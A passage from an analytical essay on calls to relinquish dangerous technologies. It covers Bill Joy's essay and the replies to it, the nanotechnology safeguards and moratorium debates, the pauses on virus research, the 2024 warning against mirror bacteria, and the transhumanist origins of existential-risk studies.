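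This argument by elimination has two weaknesses. The objection to shields applies much better to self-copying nanomachines than to vaccines or air filters. Joy also holds defences to a higher standard than bans. He told Walker that a defence against viruses would have to stop every one, which is impossible. But if knowledge alone lets a small group destroy the world, a ban would have to stop every small group too. His best reply would be that nobody has to police knowledge that nobody has discovered. That would explain why he wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge as well as the making of weapons. It also makes his proposal very broad, because much of the knowledge that lets a biologist design a plague also lets her cure one.

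### The biological weapons model

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. As Joy tells it, the government realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to develop but that hostile states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country would be safer if it never developed them. The same reasoning would apply to any weapon that is hard to invent and easy to copy, even if rival countries did not hold back. Joy hoped that the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, followed by the abolition of nuclear ones, would build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies". He thought that even without abolition, cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to 100 weapons would remove the threat of extinction from nuclear weapons.

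The American decision to give up biological weapons, which Joy used as a model, gives his proposal less support than it needs. No industry had depended on biological weapons, whereas companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for sale, and Joy admitted that these technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses. A government that followed the American example would ban engineered plagues but allow the rest of genetic engineering.

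Joy wrote that verification would be "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He reasoned that it gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work. Nuclear tests had been fairly easy to monitor because they release radioactivity. To monitor the new technologies, inspectors would need access to laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Joy expected strong resistance from companies with trade secrets and from people who valued their privacy, and he suggested new legal protection for inventions in return for openness. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke the rules, even if they suffered greatly for it. He hoped to build on work done for the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty has no inspections, so it offers little help with checking compliance.

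### Joy and the charge of Luddism

Joy wrote "I am not a Luddite" at the end of a long account of his career. He cited his life spent building computers and his belief that the Industrial Revolution had greatly improved everyone's life. He mentioned his grandmother, a nurse for almost seventy years, who opposed the overuse of antibiotics but was not an enemy of progress. He also defended his friends Amory and Hunter Lovins, who had criticised genetically engineered crops in an editorial. Soon after reading it, he had seen a newspaper article about rice engineered to contain vitamin A, under a headline that ended "Unless the Luddites win". Joy thought he and the Lovinses would welcome the rice if its developers took proper care.

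Joy quoted Kaczynski even though one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter, and Joy felt that he could easily be the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and the man "clearly a Luddite", but he thought that the label did not answer the argument. He saw merit in the passage's warning about unintended consequences, such as the resistant bacteria bred by heavy use of antibiotics. A person can accept that warning without wanting to destroy industry.

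Many readers missed this. The Register (2000) reported that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the Kaczynski quotation, although Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), Joy complained that people reading the essay on the web could not easily tell his words from the Unabomber's. Reason subtitled *Joy, to the World* "A techno-celebrity's childish manifesto".

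Some of Joy's complaints, though, are not about extinction. He thought that people who moved their minds into machines would cease to be human, and that genetic redesign could split humanity into unequal species and so undermine democracy. Citing Thoreau and the Dalai Lama, he doubted that material progress makes people happy, and he wanted outlets for human creativity "beyond the culture of perpetual economic growth". Critics of industrial society had written similar things for decades. These beliefs do not make Joy an opponent of technology in general, but they raise doubt about whether he would have welcomed intelligent robots even if somebody had shown them to be safe.

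### Kurzweil on how much to give up

Kurzweil, who had first alarmed Joy, agreed with most of his assessment of the dangers. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against commentators who thought the technologies impossible. He disagreed with Joy about the breadth, or "granularity", of relinquishment. Kaczynski would renounce all technology, while Joy, as Kurzweil understood him, would abandon whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil wanted researchers to keep working in nanotechnology but give up particular designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

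Kurzweil argued that society cannot drop a whole field. He quoted Kaczynski's passage on modern medicine and agreed that benefits and risks are deeply entangled. A government could not cancel nanotechnology as it would a single project, for example, because nanotechnology results from many separate efforts to make things smaller. Joy and Kurzweil, his best-known critic, had now both borrowed from Kaczynski but rejected his conclusion, so agreeing with him on a particular point is weak evidence of Luddism. Taken literally, Kaczynski's argument would also rule out Kurzweil's own proposal to give up only particular designs, but a single design, like nerve gas, is easier to give up than a field. Engineers could give up nanomachines that can survive outdoors and still use nanotechnology to make better solar cells.

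Kurzweil's main practical objection was that a ban on a broad field would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. This objection is weaker if the work takes a lot of equipment and cooperation, because secret researchers cannot hire openly, share results or buy specialised machinery without risk. A ban would then slow the work as well as hide it. Joy's premise that knowledge alone will be enough creates problems for both men. If he is right, secret researchers will manage with much less and bans will fail more often, but open research will also be dangerous, because terrorists could read the results.

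Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses. When they first appeared, people feared that they would eventually destroy the networks they infected, but programmers developed defences as fast as the viruses improved. He estimated that the damage came to much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. He expected critics to reply that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but he thought this strengthened his case, because people release non-lethal viruses more readily, and work less hard to stop them, than they would lethal ones.

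That is a reasonable point about effort, but it overlooks speed. Programmers can send a fix to millions of computers very quickly, whereas a disease, as Amodei observes, spreads by itself while people work to detect it, develop a vaccine and organise treatment. Comparing damage with benefits also makes sense only if people survive to collect the benefits, so one failure that killed everyone would outweigh any number of years of small damage.

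Kurzweil also wanted substantial controls, including ethical guidelines, regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance. He admitted that this would strain privacy, as Joy's inspections would. He also appealed to values, asking whether anyone would tell cancer patients that society was cancelling all bioengineered treatments. But Joy valued medical progress too, so this objection matters only if Joy meant to stop such treatments. Kurzweil did not accuse Joy of Luddism in his reply, but elsewhere, in *One Half of an Argument*, he remarked that it was "not entirely clear sometimes" that Joy had an enthusiastic side to balance his warnings.

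### More on disarmament and ageing

The philosopher Max More wrote a much angrier reply, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute promoted transhumanism, which favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", and suspected that he and Joy disagreed about both facts and values.

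More thought that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, and argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none because only responsible people would comply. "Unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament", he wrote. He thought open societies should develop the technologies faster and work on defences against them.

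The comparison with disarmament is strong where having a technology protects its owner. A country that gave up vaccine research while its enemies studied plagues would be in serious danger. But it is hard to see how American biological weapons would have protected anyone from the secret Soviet ones. More's argument is much stronger against giving up whole fields, which include the defences, than against giving up particular weapons. He accepted this himself, allowing for voluntary limits on inherently dangerous designs where safer ones were available.

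More's ethical case begins with the deaths that delay would allow. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people tolerate only because they are used to it, and he thought the technologies Joy feared could end it. The strength of this argument depends on how long a halt lasts. Around 2000, about 50 million people were dying each year from all causes, out of six billion. Suppose, very generously to More, that the new technologies would immediately have prevented all these deaths. A ten-year halt would then have led to 500 million deaths, or about 8 per cent of everyone alive. Even if we ignore future generations, that halt would have been justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 8 percentage points. A permanent halt would eventually deny everyone a longer life, and More's objection to that is much harder to answer.

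He also wrote that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate" and valued knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits. No discovery about nanomachines could settle that disagreement. Under Jonas's principle, More was free to take such a gamble with his own life, but developing the technologies would have imposed it on everyone.

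Of the three main replies, More's comes closest to accusing Joy of Luddism. He placed Joy in a long line of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge, and Joy had proposed to limit knowledge. But More also took the danger of runaway superintelligence seriously and wanted people to think harder about how to restrain it, so he did not regard the fear itself as a sign of hostility to technology.

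### Brown and Duguid on what Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, called Joy "no luddite" in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they pointed out that Einstein and Oppenheimer had also warned about a technology they understood better than almost anyone. They criticized Joy for looking at technology in isolation, as optimists also tend to, and leaving out the governments, courts, markets and protest movements that slow technology down and change its direction.

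Nuclear power was one of their main examples. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted that cars would run on nuclear plants the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but technical problems, protest and regulation kept the number to about 100. Genetically modified crops had recently met similar resistance. The company Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces of it were found where they should not have been.

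These cases show that society can slow a technology, but not that it slows the dangerous ones. Nuclear power stalled in the United States while governments built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. The restraints that Brown and Duguid describe also include boycotts and protests by people whom supporters of genetically modified crops called Luddites. If such resistance helps keep technology safe, calling someone a Luddite is an even worse reason to ignore their warning.

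Brown and Duguid were also more sceptical than Kurzweil about the technologies themselves. Nanomachines existed mainly as computer simulations, and anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. Thomas Malthus had calculated two centuries earlier that the world's population would grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only nine-fold. The population grew about six-fold, and food kept pace. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. Early nanomachines would be fragile and would need special conditions that people could control. This dependence on surroundings is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory accident would suddenly produce grey goo, but it is less reassuring about an engineered disease, because the surroundings such a disease needs are people.

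Their view of intelligent machines has held up worst. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a robotics conference in 2000 where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people on a scale from zero to five, and collectively chose zero. Joy's guess that intelligent machines might be possible by 2030 now looks much better. By January 2026, Amodei was worried that a language model could guide an untrained person step by step through making a biological weapon.

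Brown and Duguid thought that warnings like Joy's could be "self-unfulfilling prophecies", because people who hear them act to prevent what was predicted. But they also warned that exaggerated fears do harm, as when Malthus's forecast helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. They wanted new institutions in place of Joy's appeal to scientists to refuse dangerous work. That contrast understates Joy's proposal, since treaties and inspections are institutions too, and he told Walker that society would need new ways of making such decisions. Brown and Duguid disagree with him mostly about what is feasible, and neither position implies hostility to technology.

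### Joy's answers to the five questions

The question about other technologies is the easiest of the five to answer for Joy. He had built computers for 25 years, and in a 2003 interview with Reiss he described plans for a wall of overlapping projectors in his New York apartment, each with a small computer attached. His main reason for giving up the three technologies was the risk of extinction, although he also had doubts about economic growth and about machines that would replace human bodies. He proposed the kinds of remedies that an arms-control campaigner would.

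His target is much less clear, and his essay doesn't list the experiments he would forbid. Kurzweil and More both thought he was asking people to give up entire fields. They had reason to, since he wanted to limit knowledge as well as weapons and thought useful and dangerous work would be hard to tell apart. But he also approved of the vitamin A rice, and said his major concern about genetic engineering was a narrower one, a man-made plague. When he discussed verification, he wrote only of relinquishing "certain" technologies in the three fields. Kurzweil reported that Joy agreed in their debates that technology should progress.

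Joy also did not say what would make it acceptable to resume the research. The Asilomar scientists had described the knowledge or containment that would let their experiments resume. Joy offered only the hope that humanity might agree on what it wanted and where it was going. He told Reiss that the essay would have been less striking if it had included a set of solutions. Soon after the essay appeared, he published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post*, but he then held back a book of proposals because they did not satisfy him.

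Joy admired technology and feared a catastrophe, but whether he opposed technology in practice depends on how much of the three fields he wanted to give up, which his essay does not make clear. The fields include much of modern medicine and computing. If he meant all of them, with no stated end, people working in those fields would have found his proposal little different from outright opposition. If he meant only things that might multiply out of control, his proposal was close to what Kurzweil wanted, and most of their quarrel disappears.

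Joy later moved towards the narrower version. In 2003 he told Reiss that scientists should police themselves and that society should "give the good guys a head start". The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* agreed with the second suggestion, although Drexler had founded the institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology, which Joy had wanted to restrain.

In October 2005, after government and university scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and published its genome, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) responded in a newspaper article, *A recipe for destruction*. They noted that the virus had killed 50 million people. In an extract on Boing Boing (2005), they call the publication "extremely foolish", because a person could make the virus from its genetic sequence without any rare material like plutonium. They asked scientific organisations to agree on limits to such publications.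 They also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses, as Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy Protest Risky Natural Nanomachine Recipe Publication* records. Kurzweil now supported a limit on knowledge, and Joy supported building the kind of defence he had dismissed five years earlier. Even a limit this narrow is hard to enforce once the information is out. According to Amodei, in a later MIT study, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled a request containing the 1918 sequence.

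## Nanotechnology and biotechnology: rejecting a field or banning one thing within it

Joy never made clear whether he wanted to stop whole fields or only the things in them that could multiply out of control. Since 2000, other people have made one demand or the other more clearly. In nanotechnology, engineers who wanted the field to advance proposed ruling out one kind of machine, while campaigners asked for a much wider halt. In biotechnology, campaigners have long opposed genetically modified crops in general, while biologists have asked for halts to a few virus experiments and, most recently, to the creation of one kind of organism.

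### Nanomachines that could not survive in the wild

Grey goo, the disaster Drexler imagined in 1986, requires a machine that carries complete instructions for building itself, contains the tools to follow them, and can find its fuel and materials in the environment. Engineers who supported nanotechnology proposed ensuring that no machine could do all three.

The Foresight Institute drafted guidelines at a workshop in California in February 1999 and published a revised version the following year. Their central rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could make the machine depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped, or could build it to stop working on a set date. The designer could also encrypt the building plan so that a single copying error would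 scramble all of it, which would keep the machines from evolving. The organisers invited Joy to a session in May 2000, a month after his essay appeared, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

Ralph Merkle, who took part in the workshop, favoured a more thorough safeguard called the broadcast architecture. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that Drexler's original machine, like a living thing, carried a full set of its own plans. In the broadcast design, a central computer keeps the plans and sends instructions, for example as pulses of pressure, to many simple constructors. These carry out each step as they receive it and store nothing, so a constructor that escaped would receive no instructions and could not build anything. Ribosomes work in much the same way, making a cell's proteins by following messages copied from its DNA.

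These safeguards protect much better against accidents than against malice, because a hostile engineer could leave them out. The Foresight group declined to endorse a treaty, arguing that a ban obeyed by 99.99 per cent of people would leave the technology to the other 0.01 per cent. But those people would ignore the guidelines too. The guidelines' real advantage over a ban is that they would let everyone else keep developing the technology, including defences against its misuse.

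### The ETC Group's two halts

The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, had helped to keep genetically modified crops out of Europe and Africa, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003). In January 2003, the group's *The Big Down* (2003) called on governments to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials while an international process evaluated them. It also argued that molecular manufacturing, Drexler's predicted method of building products molecule by molecule, should not go ahead, even in the laboratory, without "broad societal understanding and assessment".

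Grey goo was only a small part of the case, and the ETC Group later pointed out that four of the report's 80 pages dealt with molecular manufacturing. The group was more worried about nanoparticles, tiny specks of material that companies were already putting into products, because hardly anyone had studied their effects on health. It also feared that a few corporations would gain control of the basic materials of industry, that the poor would lose out as they had in earlier industrial revolutions, and that invisible machines would help governments suppress dissent. It thought "green goo", meaning self-replicating organisms engineered to do the work of machines, was a likelier danger than grey goo.

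Some supporters of nanotechnology took ETC seriously. The Foresight Institute's president, Christine Peterson, told the Taipei Times (2003) that it was wrong to make fun of ETC's director, Pat Mooney, whom she called sincere and smart. Kevin Ausman, who helped run a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, credited ETC with being the first group outside science to raise the toxicity of nanomaterials, but considered green goo science fiction. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, objected in Nanotechnology Now that a global shutdown would drive the work underground, the same objection Kurzweil had made to Joy.

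Reason's *The Smaller the Better* accused Mooney of wanting to delay technologies that he believed could end hunger and disease. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because ETC thought that a technology's owners would decide who benefited from it, so a machine that could end hunger might not do so. But that reasoning makes the halt ETC wanted very hard to end, because no laboratory test can show that a technology will have good owners. ETC's report also states two general laws: that it takes a full human generation to understand what a new technology will do, and that for every "so-called 'Luddite'" who tries to control a technology, a powerful elite is imposing technologies on everyone else.

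### What happened to grey goo

In June 2003 the British government commissioned the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Many participants at a workshop for the study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The academies' final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence that anyone would build such machines in the foreseeable future. It concluded that most nanotechnologies posed no new risks and that there was no case for the moratorium ETC proposed.

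The academies did share ETC's concern about nanoparticles that can come loose and enter the body. They wanted regulators to treat these as new chemicals, even when the same substance was already used in larger pieces. They also recommended a halt, but only to the release of loose nanoparticles to clean up polluted soil or water, and only until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The Register attributed the report's cautious tone to the battering science had taken over genetically modified food.

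ETC Group (2004) complained that the academies could dismiss self-replication only because they treated nanotechnology and genetic engineering as separate subjects. The criticism was fair because bacteria already copy themselves, so an engineer who starts with a bacterium does not have to invent a replicator.

In the same year Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines, and that a factory of specialised tools would be simpler and more efficient. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares a machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket. If that is right, grey goo is very unlikely to happen by accident, since making a machine that could operate outdoors would take a lot of extra work. Jacobstein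 still thought that determined terrorists might manage it, with considerable difficulty. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and distracted people from issues such as competition between countries.

Drexler had started that talk, but he feared a specific accident, and when he found a design that avoided it, he said so. The worry about particles has lasted longer. In 2022 the European Union banned the food colouring titanium dioxide, which contains some nanoparticles, because its food safety agency could not rule out damage to DNA.

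### The Mexican letter bombs

On 8 August 2011 a parcel arrived at the Mexico City campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology for Armando Herrera Corral, who directed its technology-transfer centre. He asked his colleague Alejandro Aceves López, a robotics researcher, to open it. A pipe bomb inside exploded, driving metal into Aceves's lung and burning Herrera's legs. The police said that most of the dynamite had failed to explode and could have destroyed the building. Phillips (2012), in *Armed Resistance*, reports that a group called Individuals Tending Towards Savagery claimed the attack the next day in a 5,500-word text against nanotechnology. Earlier that year the group had sent two bombs to the head of nanotechnology at another university, and one of them wounded a security guard.

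Physics Today's *Nanotechnologists are targets of Unabomber copycat* (2011) notes that the group cited Kaczynski as an inspiration. According to a press report quoted in IEEE Spectrum, its text expressed a fear that nanoparticles would reproduce uncontrollably and form a grey goo that ended life on Earth. Nanoparticles are inert specks that cannot reproduce, and seven years earlier Drexler had withdrawn his warning about accidents. But these facts probably would not have changed the bombers' minds, because their text blamed technology and civilisation as a whole for any environmental catastrophe. The group also sent an incendiary device to Greenpeace Mexico, which it considered too soft. As in Kaczynski's later writing, the forecast of disaster was an extra argument for something the group already wanted.

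Some Mexican researchers told Phillips that more moderate groups, including ETC, were stoking fears about nanotechnology. Silvia Ribeiro, ETC's Latin America director, denied any link to the bombers and condemned their violence, which she said helped nanotechnology by making people choose "nanotech or the bomb". By then she wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, considerably more than ETC had asked for in 2003.

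### Modified crops and dangerous viruses

The campaign against genetically modified crops was the largest fight over biotechnology in these years. European governments approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and activists tore up field trials in several countries. Opponents said the crops might harm health or wildlife, would give seed companies power over farmers, and were unnatural. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that eating modified crops was riskier than eating ordinary ones, which answers the objection about health but not the one about seed companies.

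The rice with added vitamin A, which Joy had approved of, avoided much of the second objection because its inventors arranged for poor farmers to grow it without paying for a licence. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021. In 2024, after Greenpeace and a farmers' network sued, judges revoked the permit until the developers could prove the rice safe. Proof of safety would be an exit condition if it could be met, but critics of the campaign argue that no food could meet the standard the rice's opponents demand.

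Even so, the campaign did not reject biotechnology as a whole. Diabetics have injected insulin from modified bacteria since the 1980s with little protest, and Greenpeace objects mainly to releasing modified organisms into the environment, a position fairly close to the Foresight rule against replicators in the wild. But ETC, under an earlier name, coined the term "Terminator" in 1998 for a method of making a crop's seeds sterile. Sterile crops cannot spread, so the method was a biological version of the safeguards that Foresight recommended. ETC fought it anyway because farmers would have to buy new seed every year, so it evidently cared more about who controlled the crops than about whether they would escape.

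Biologists who wanted to pause work on viruses chose much narrower targets. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day halt to such experiments so that governments could discuss them. The halt lasted a year and ended in countries that had set conditions for the work.

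In October 2014, after accidents at US government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for such projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause, to last until his science office wrote a stricter policy. This pause covers research that could make any germ or toxin more dangerous in certain ways. The order also ended American funding for such research in China and Iran.

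The people who called for each of these pauses feared an epidemic and wanted rules for certain experiments, not an end to virology. But the 2025 order covers far more than the 2012 halt, which applied to one type of influenza. A pause can therefore begin with one experiment and expand to much of a field in about a decade.

### What a mirror bacterium is

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each main building block, making proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with every such molecule reversed. Somebody would have to build it, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

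Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes two possible routes. Biologists may learn to assemble a normal bacterium from synthetic DNA, proteins and fats, and could then repeat the process with mirror versions of those parts. Alternatively, they may engineer a normal bacterium to make mirror molecules and convert it step by step. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so drugs made from them could last longer.

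That resistance to being broken down is also the main reason to fear mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In one important defence, the body cuts an invader's proteins into pieces and displays them to immune cells, which then help produce antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria constantly leak into the body through small wounds and the lining of the gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed their host. They would not need the special adaptations that ordinary germs use to infect a particular species, so the same bacterium might infect people, animals and plants.

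Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Food would be more of a problem because many nutrients come in the wrong form, but common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow solely on nutrients that are identical to their own mirror image. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out that a mirror bacterium would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They do not predict human extinction, and they call their analysis uncertain. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

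### The warning of December 2024

Thirty-eight scientists signed the article in *Science*, and a 299-page technical report accompanied it. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some had spent years working towards the technology. Craig Venter, whose team made the first cell with a synthetic genome in 2010, signed the article, as did John Glass, who works on synthetic cells at the institute Venter founded. Most of the group at first doubted the danger.

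Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They say governments should not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders should not pay for it. They would also prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell, and suggest monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. They ask for no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs and research, and say much work on non-mirror synthetic cells should continue. They also support research on detecting mirror bacteria and on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, since neither requires building the organism.

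The safeguards they reject closely resemble the ones Foresight proposed for nanomachines. A bacterium can be made to depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, as in the "vitamin" idea, but they argue that it might evolve a way around this and that, once it existed, someone could easily engineer the safeguard out. Merkle's solution would not work either, because a bacterium that multiplies on its own has to carry its own genes. Unlike Drexler in 2004, biologists have not found a design that removes the danger.

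The warning has had wide support. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, comes from Glass, who told *Nature* in 2025 that almost everyone agrees about this. Ireland adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think. According to kz24.news, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and in September specialists met in Singapore to discuss regulation. None of these steps is binding on laboratories. The signatories who wrote in Think Global Health estimate that the technology is 10 to 30 years away.

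### ETC and the mirror-life scientists compared

| Question | ETC Group | Adamala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Sale of new nanomaterials and all molecular manufacturing; by 2012, all nanotechnology research | Mirror organisms, and a full mirror genome or set of proteins |
| Ground | Toxic particles, corporate monopoly, harm to the poor, surveillance, runaway organisms | Lethal infections across many species and ecosystems |
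| Remedy | Moratoriums, and an international convention to evaluate new technologies | No permission or funding, and controls on key components |
| Exit condition | Broad public understanding and assessment | Compelling evidence that mirror life is not extraordinarily dangerous |
| Other technologies | Fought modified crops and sterile seeds; thinks some technologies can be helpful in a fair society | Many build synthetic cells or mirror molecules themselves |

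ETC's position was very different from Kaczynski's. It wanted public control over new technologies, and said in its report that it hoped to avoid discouraging "the safe exploration" of nanotechnology's benefits. But most of its objections would apply to almost any profitable invention in an unequal world, so an engineer could do little to meet them. The mirror-life authors object only to mirror life, for one main reason, and several gave up an ambition of their own.

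Their condition for lifting the ban is harder to meet than it looks, because nobody can safely release a few mirror bacteria to see what happens. Tests of mirror molecules on immune cells might show that bodies cope better than expected, but not that a living mirror bacterium would not spread through forests and oceans. The ban may therefore be permanent. Little would be lost if the authors are right that chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways.

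### Whether a narrow ban stays narrow

Scientists in neighbouring fields have reason to fear even a ban on one organism. A funder that does not understand the details may refuse any project with "mirror" in its title, and students may choose a safer subject. The pauses in virus research show that restrictions can affect work beyond their intended target. The American halt of 2014 stopped 21 projects, ten of which officials later exempted. Some of the MERS researchers had been adapting the virus to mice so that they could test treatments. After the 2025 order, the US National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, though few people worried about laboratory-made pandemics had that disease in mind.

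"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" tries to keep its proposed ban from spreading to related research by listing what should continue as well as what should stop. The work it would ban is also easier to recognise than an experiment "likely" to make a virus more dangerous, because nobody would assemble a complete mirror genome by accident. A further argument for the ban is that an accident would damage related research far more than the ban would. After the row over genetically modified food, nanotechnologists worried about a public backlash even though their own field had not yet hurt anybody.

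Foresight's point about the few who ignore a ban is more troubling here, because a single laboratory could be enough. The proposed rules rely on the difficulty of the work, and are meant to leave anyone who attempts a mirror bacterium with several hard, expensive and slow steps. Prohibiting only the last step would restrict drug research least, but it would do little to stop a laboratory that had already completed the others. Prohibiting earlier steps would block more useful work. A mirror ribosome, for example, could make mirror-image drugs much more cheaply, but it would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell. Under the proposal, governments would review the rules regularly as science opens up new routes to mirror life, so the list of forbidden steps may well grow.

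## How advocates of technology founded the study of existential risk

Several of the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had once hoped to build them. Advocates of technology also helped found the study of existential risk. Nick Bostrom, who gave the subject its name, and several other early researchers were transhumanists who expected technology to end ageing and greatly increase human intelligence. This history makes it hard to call the field Luddite, but it has also led to the opposite complaint, that the field's researchers are too fond of technology to judge it fairly.

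### Transhumanists who expected a disaster

In 1998 twenty-two transhumanists, including Bostrom and Max More, wrote a statement of the movement's aims. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 2009), the version that the organisation Humanity+ adopted, expresses hope of overcoming ageing, involuntary suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth". It also warns that the misuse of new technologies could destroy most or all of what people value, and calls for the reduction of existential risks to be an urgent and well-funded priority.

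Bostrom came across such ideas in the 1990s, when he became a transhumanist, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. He set out the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks*, where he thanks members of Drexler's Foresight Institute and Bill Joy for discussing the paper with him. Bostrom (2002) wrote there that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. The following year, in the Transhumanist FAQ, an introduction to the movement, Bostrom (2003) called any estimate below 20 per cent "unduly optimistic". A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reported that people who had studied the question typically estimated 10 to 20 per cent for this century.

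These figures cover different periods, and all rest on personal judgement. But an organisation that promotes technology has little to gain by telling newcomers that the chance of disaster is at least one in five, so Bostrom was probably sincere.

He nevertheless rejected Joy's proposal to give up genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil and More had already given most of his reasons, but he added that the poorest people may be willing to accept more risk for a better life. He was equally unsympathetic to environmentalists who wanted to return to life before industry, which he described as poor, sick and exhausting. He thought such a society could support only a few hundred million people decently, so about 90 per cent of the population "would somehow have to vanish".

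Transhumanists gave the study of existential risk its name, its standard definition and much of its early theory. Russell and Einstein had already expressed the fear of extinction in 1955. Bostrom (2009) listed three serious books on the subject from the years around 2000, by the philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and the legal scholar Richard Posner, none of whom wrote as a transhumanist.

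### How Yudkowsky came to fear extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and became one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes his childhood enthusiasm for technology. At nine he read a book by the science-fiction author Jerry Pournelle that argued against the predictions of famine and exhausted resources common in the 1960s and 1970s. He grew up dividing people into the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination, anaesthetics and steam engines.

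He also distrusted anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, suspecting they wanted applause or a pretext for regulation. In 2008 he still thought this distrust had some basis, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs but causes at least 20,000 by delaying good ones. One reader objected that the estimate leaves out the worthless medicines that nobody tries to sell because a regulator would stop them.

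Yudkowsky's view began to change in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts claimed that defending against hostile nanomachines would be easy. He replied that nobody could even secure a computer network, and that attackers had held the advantage over defenders since the invention of nuclear weapons. While arguing, he realised for the first time that humanity might not survive.

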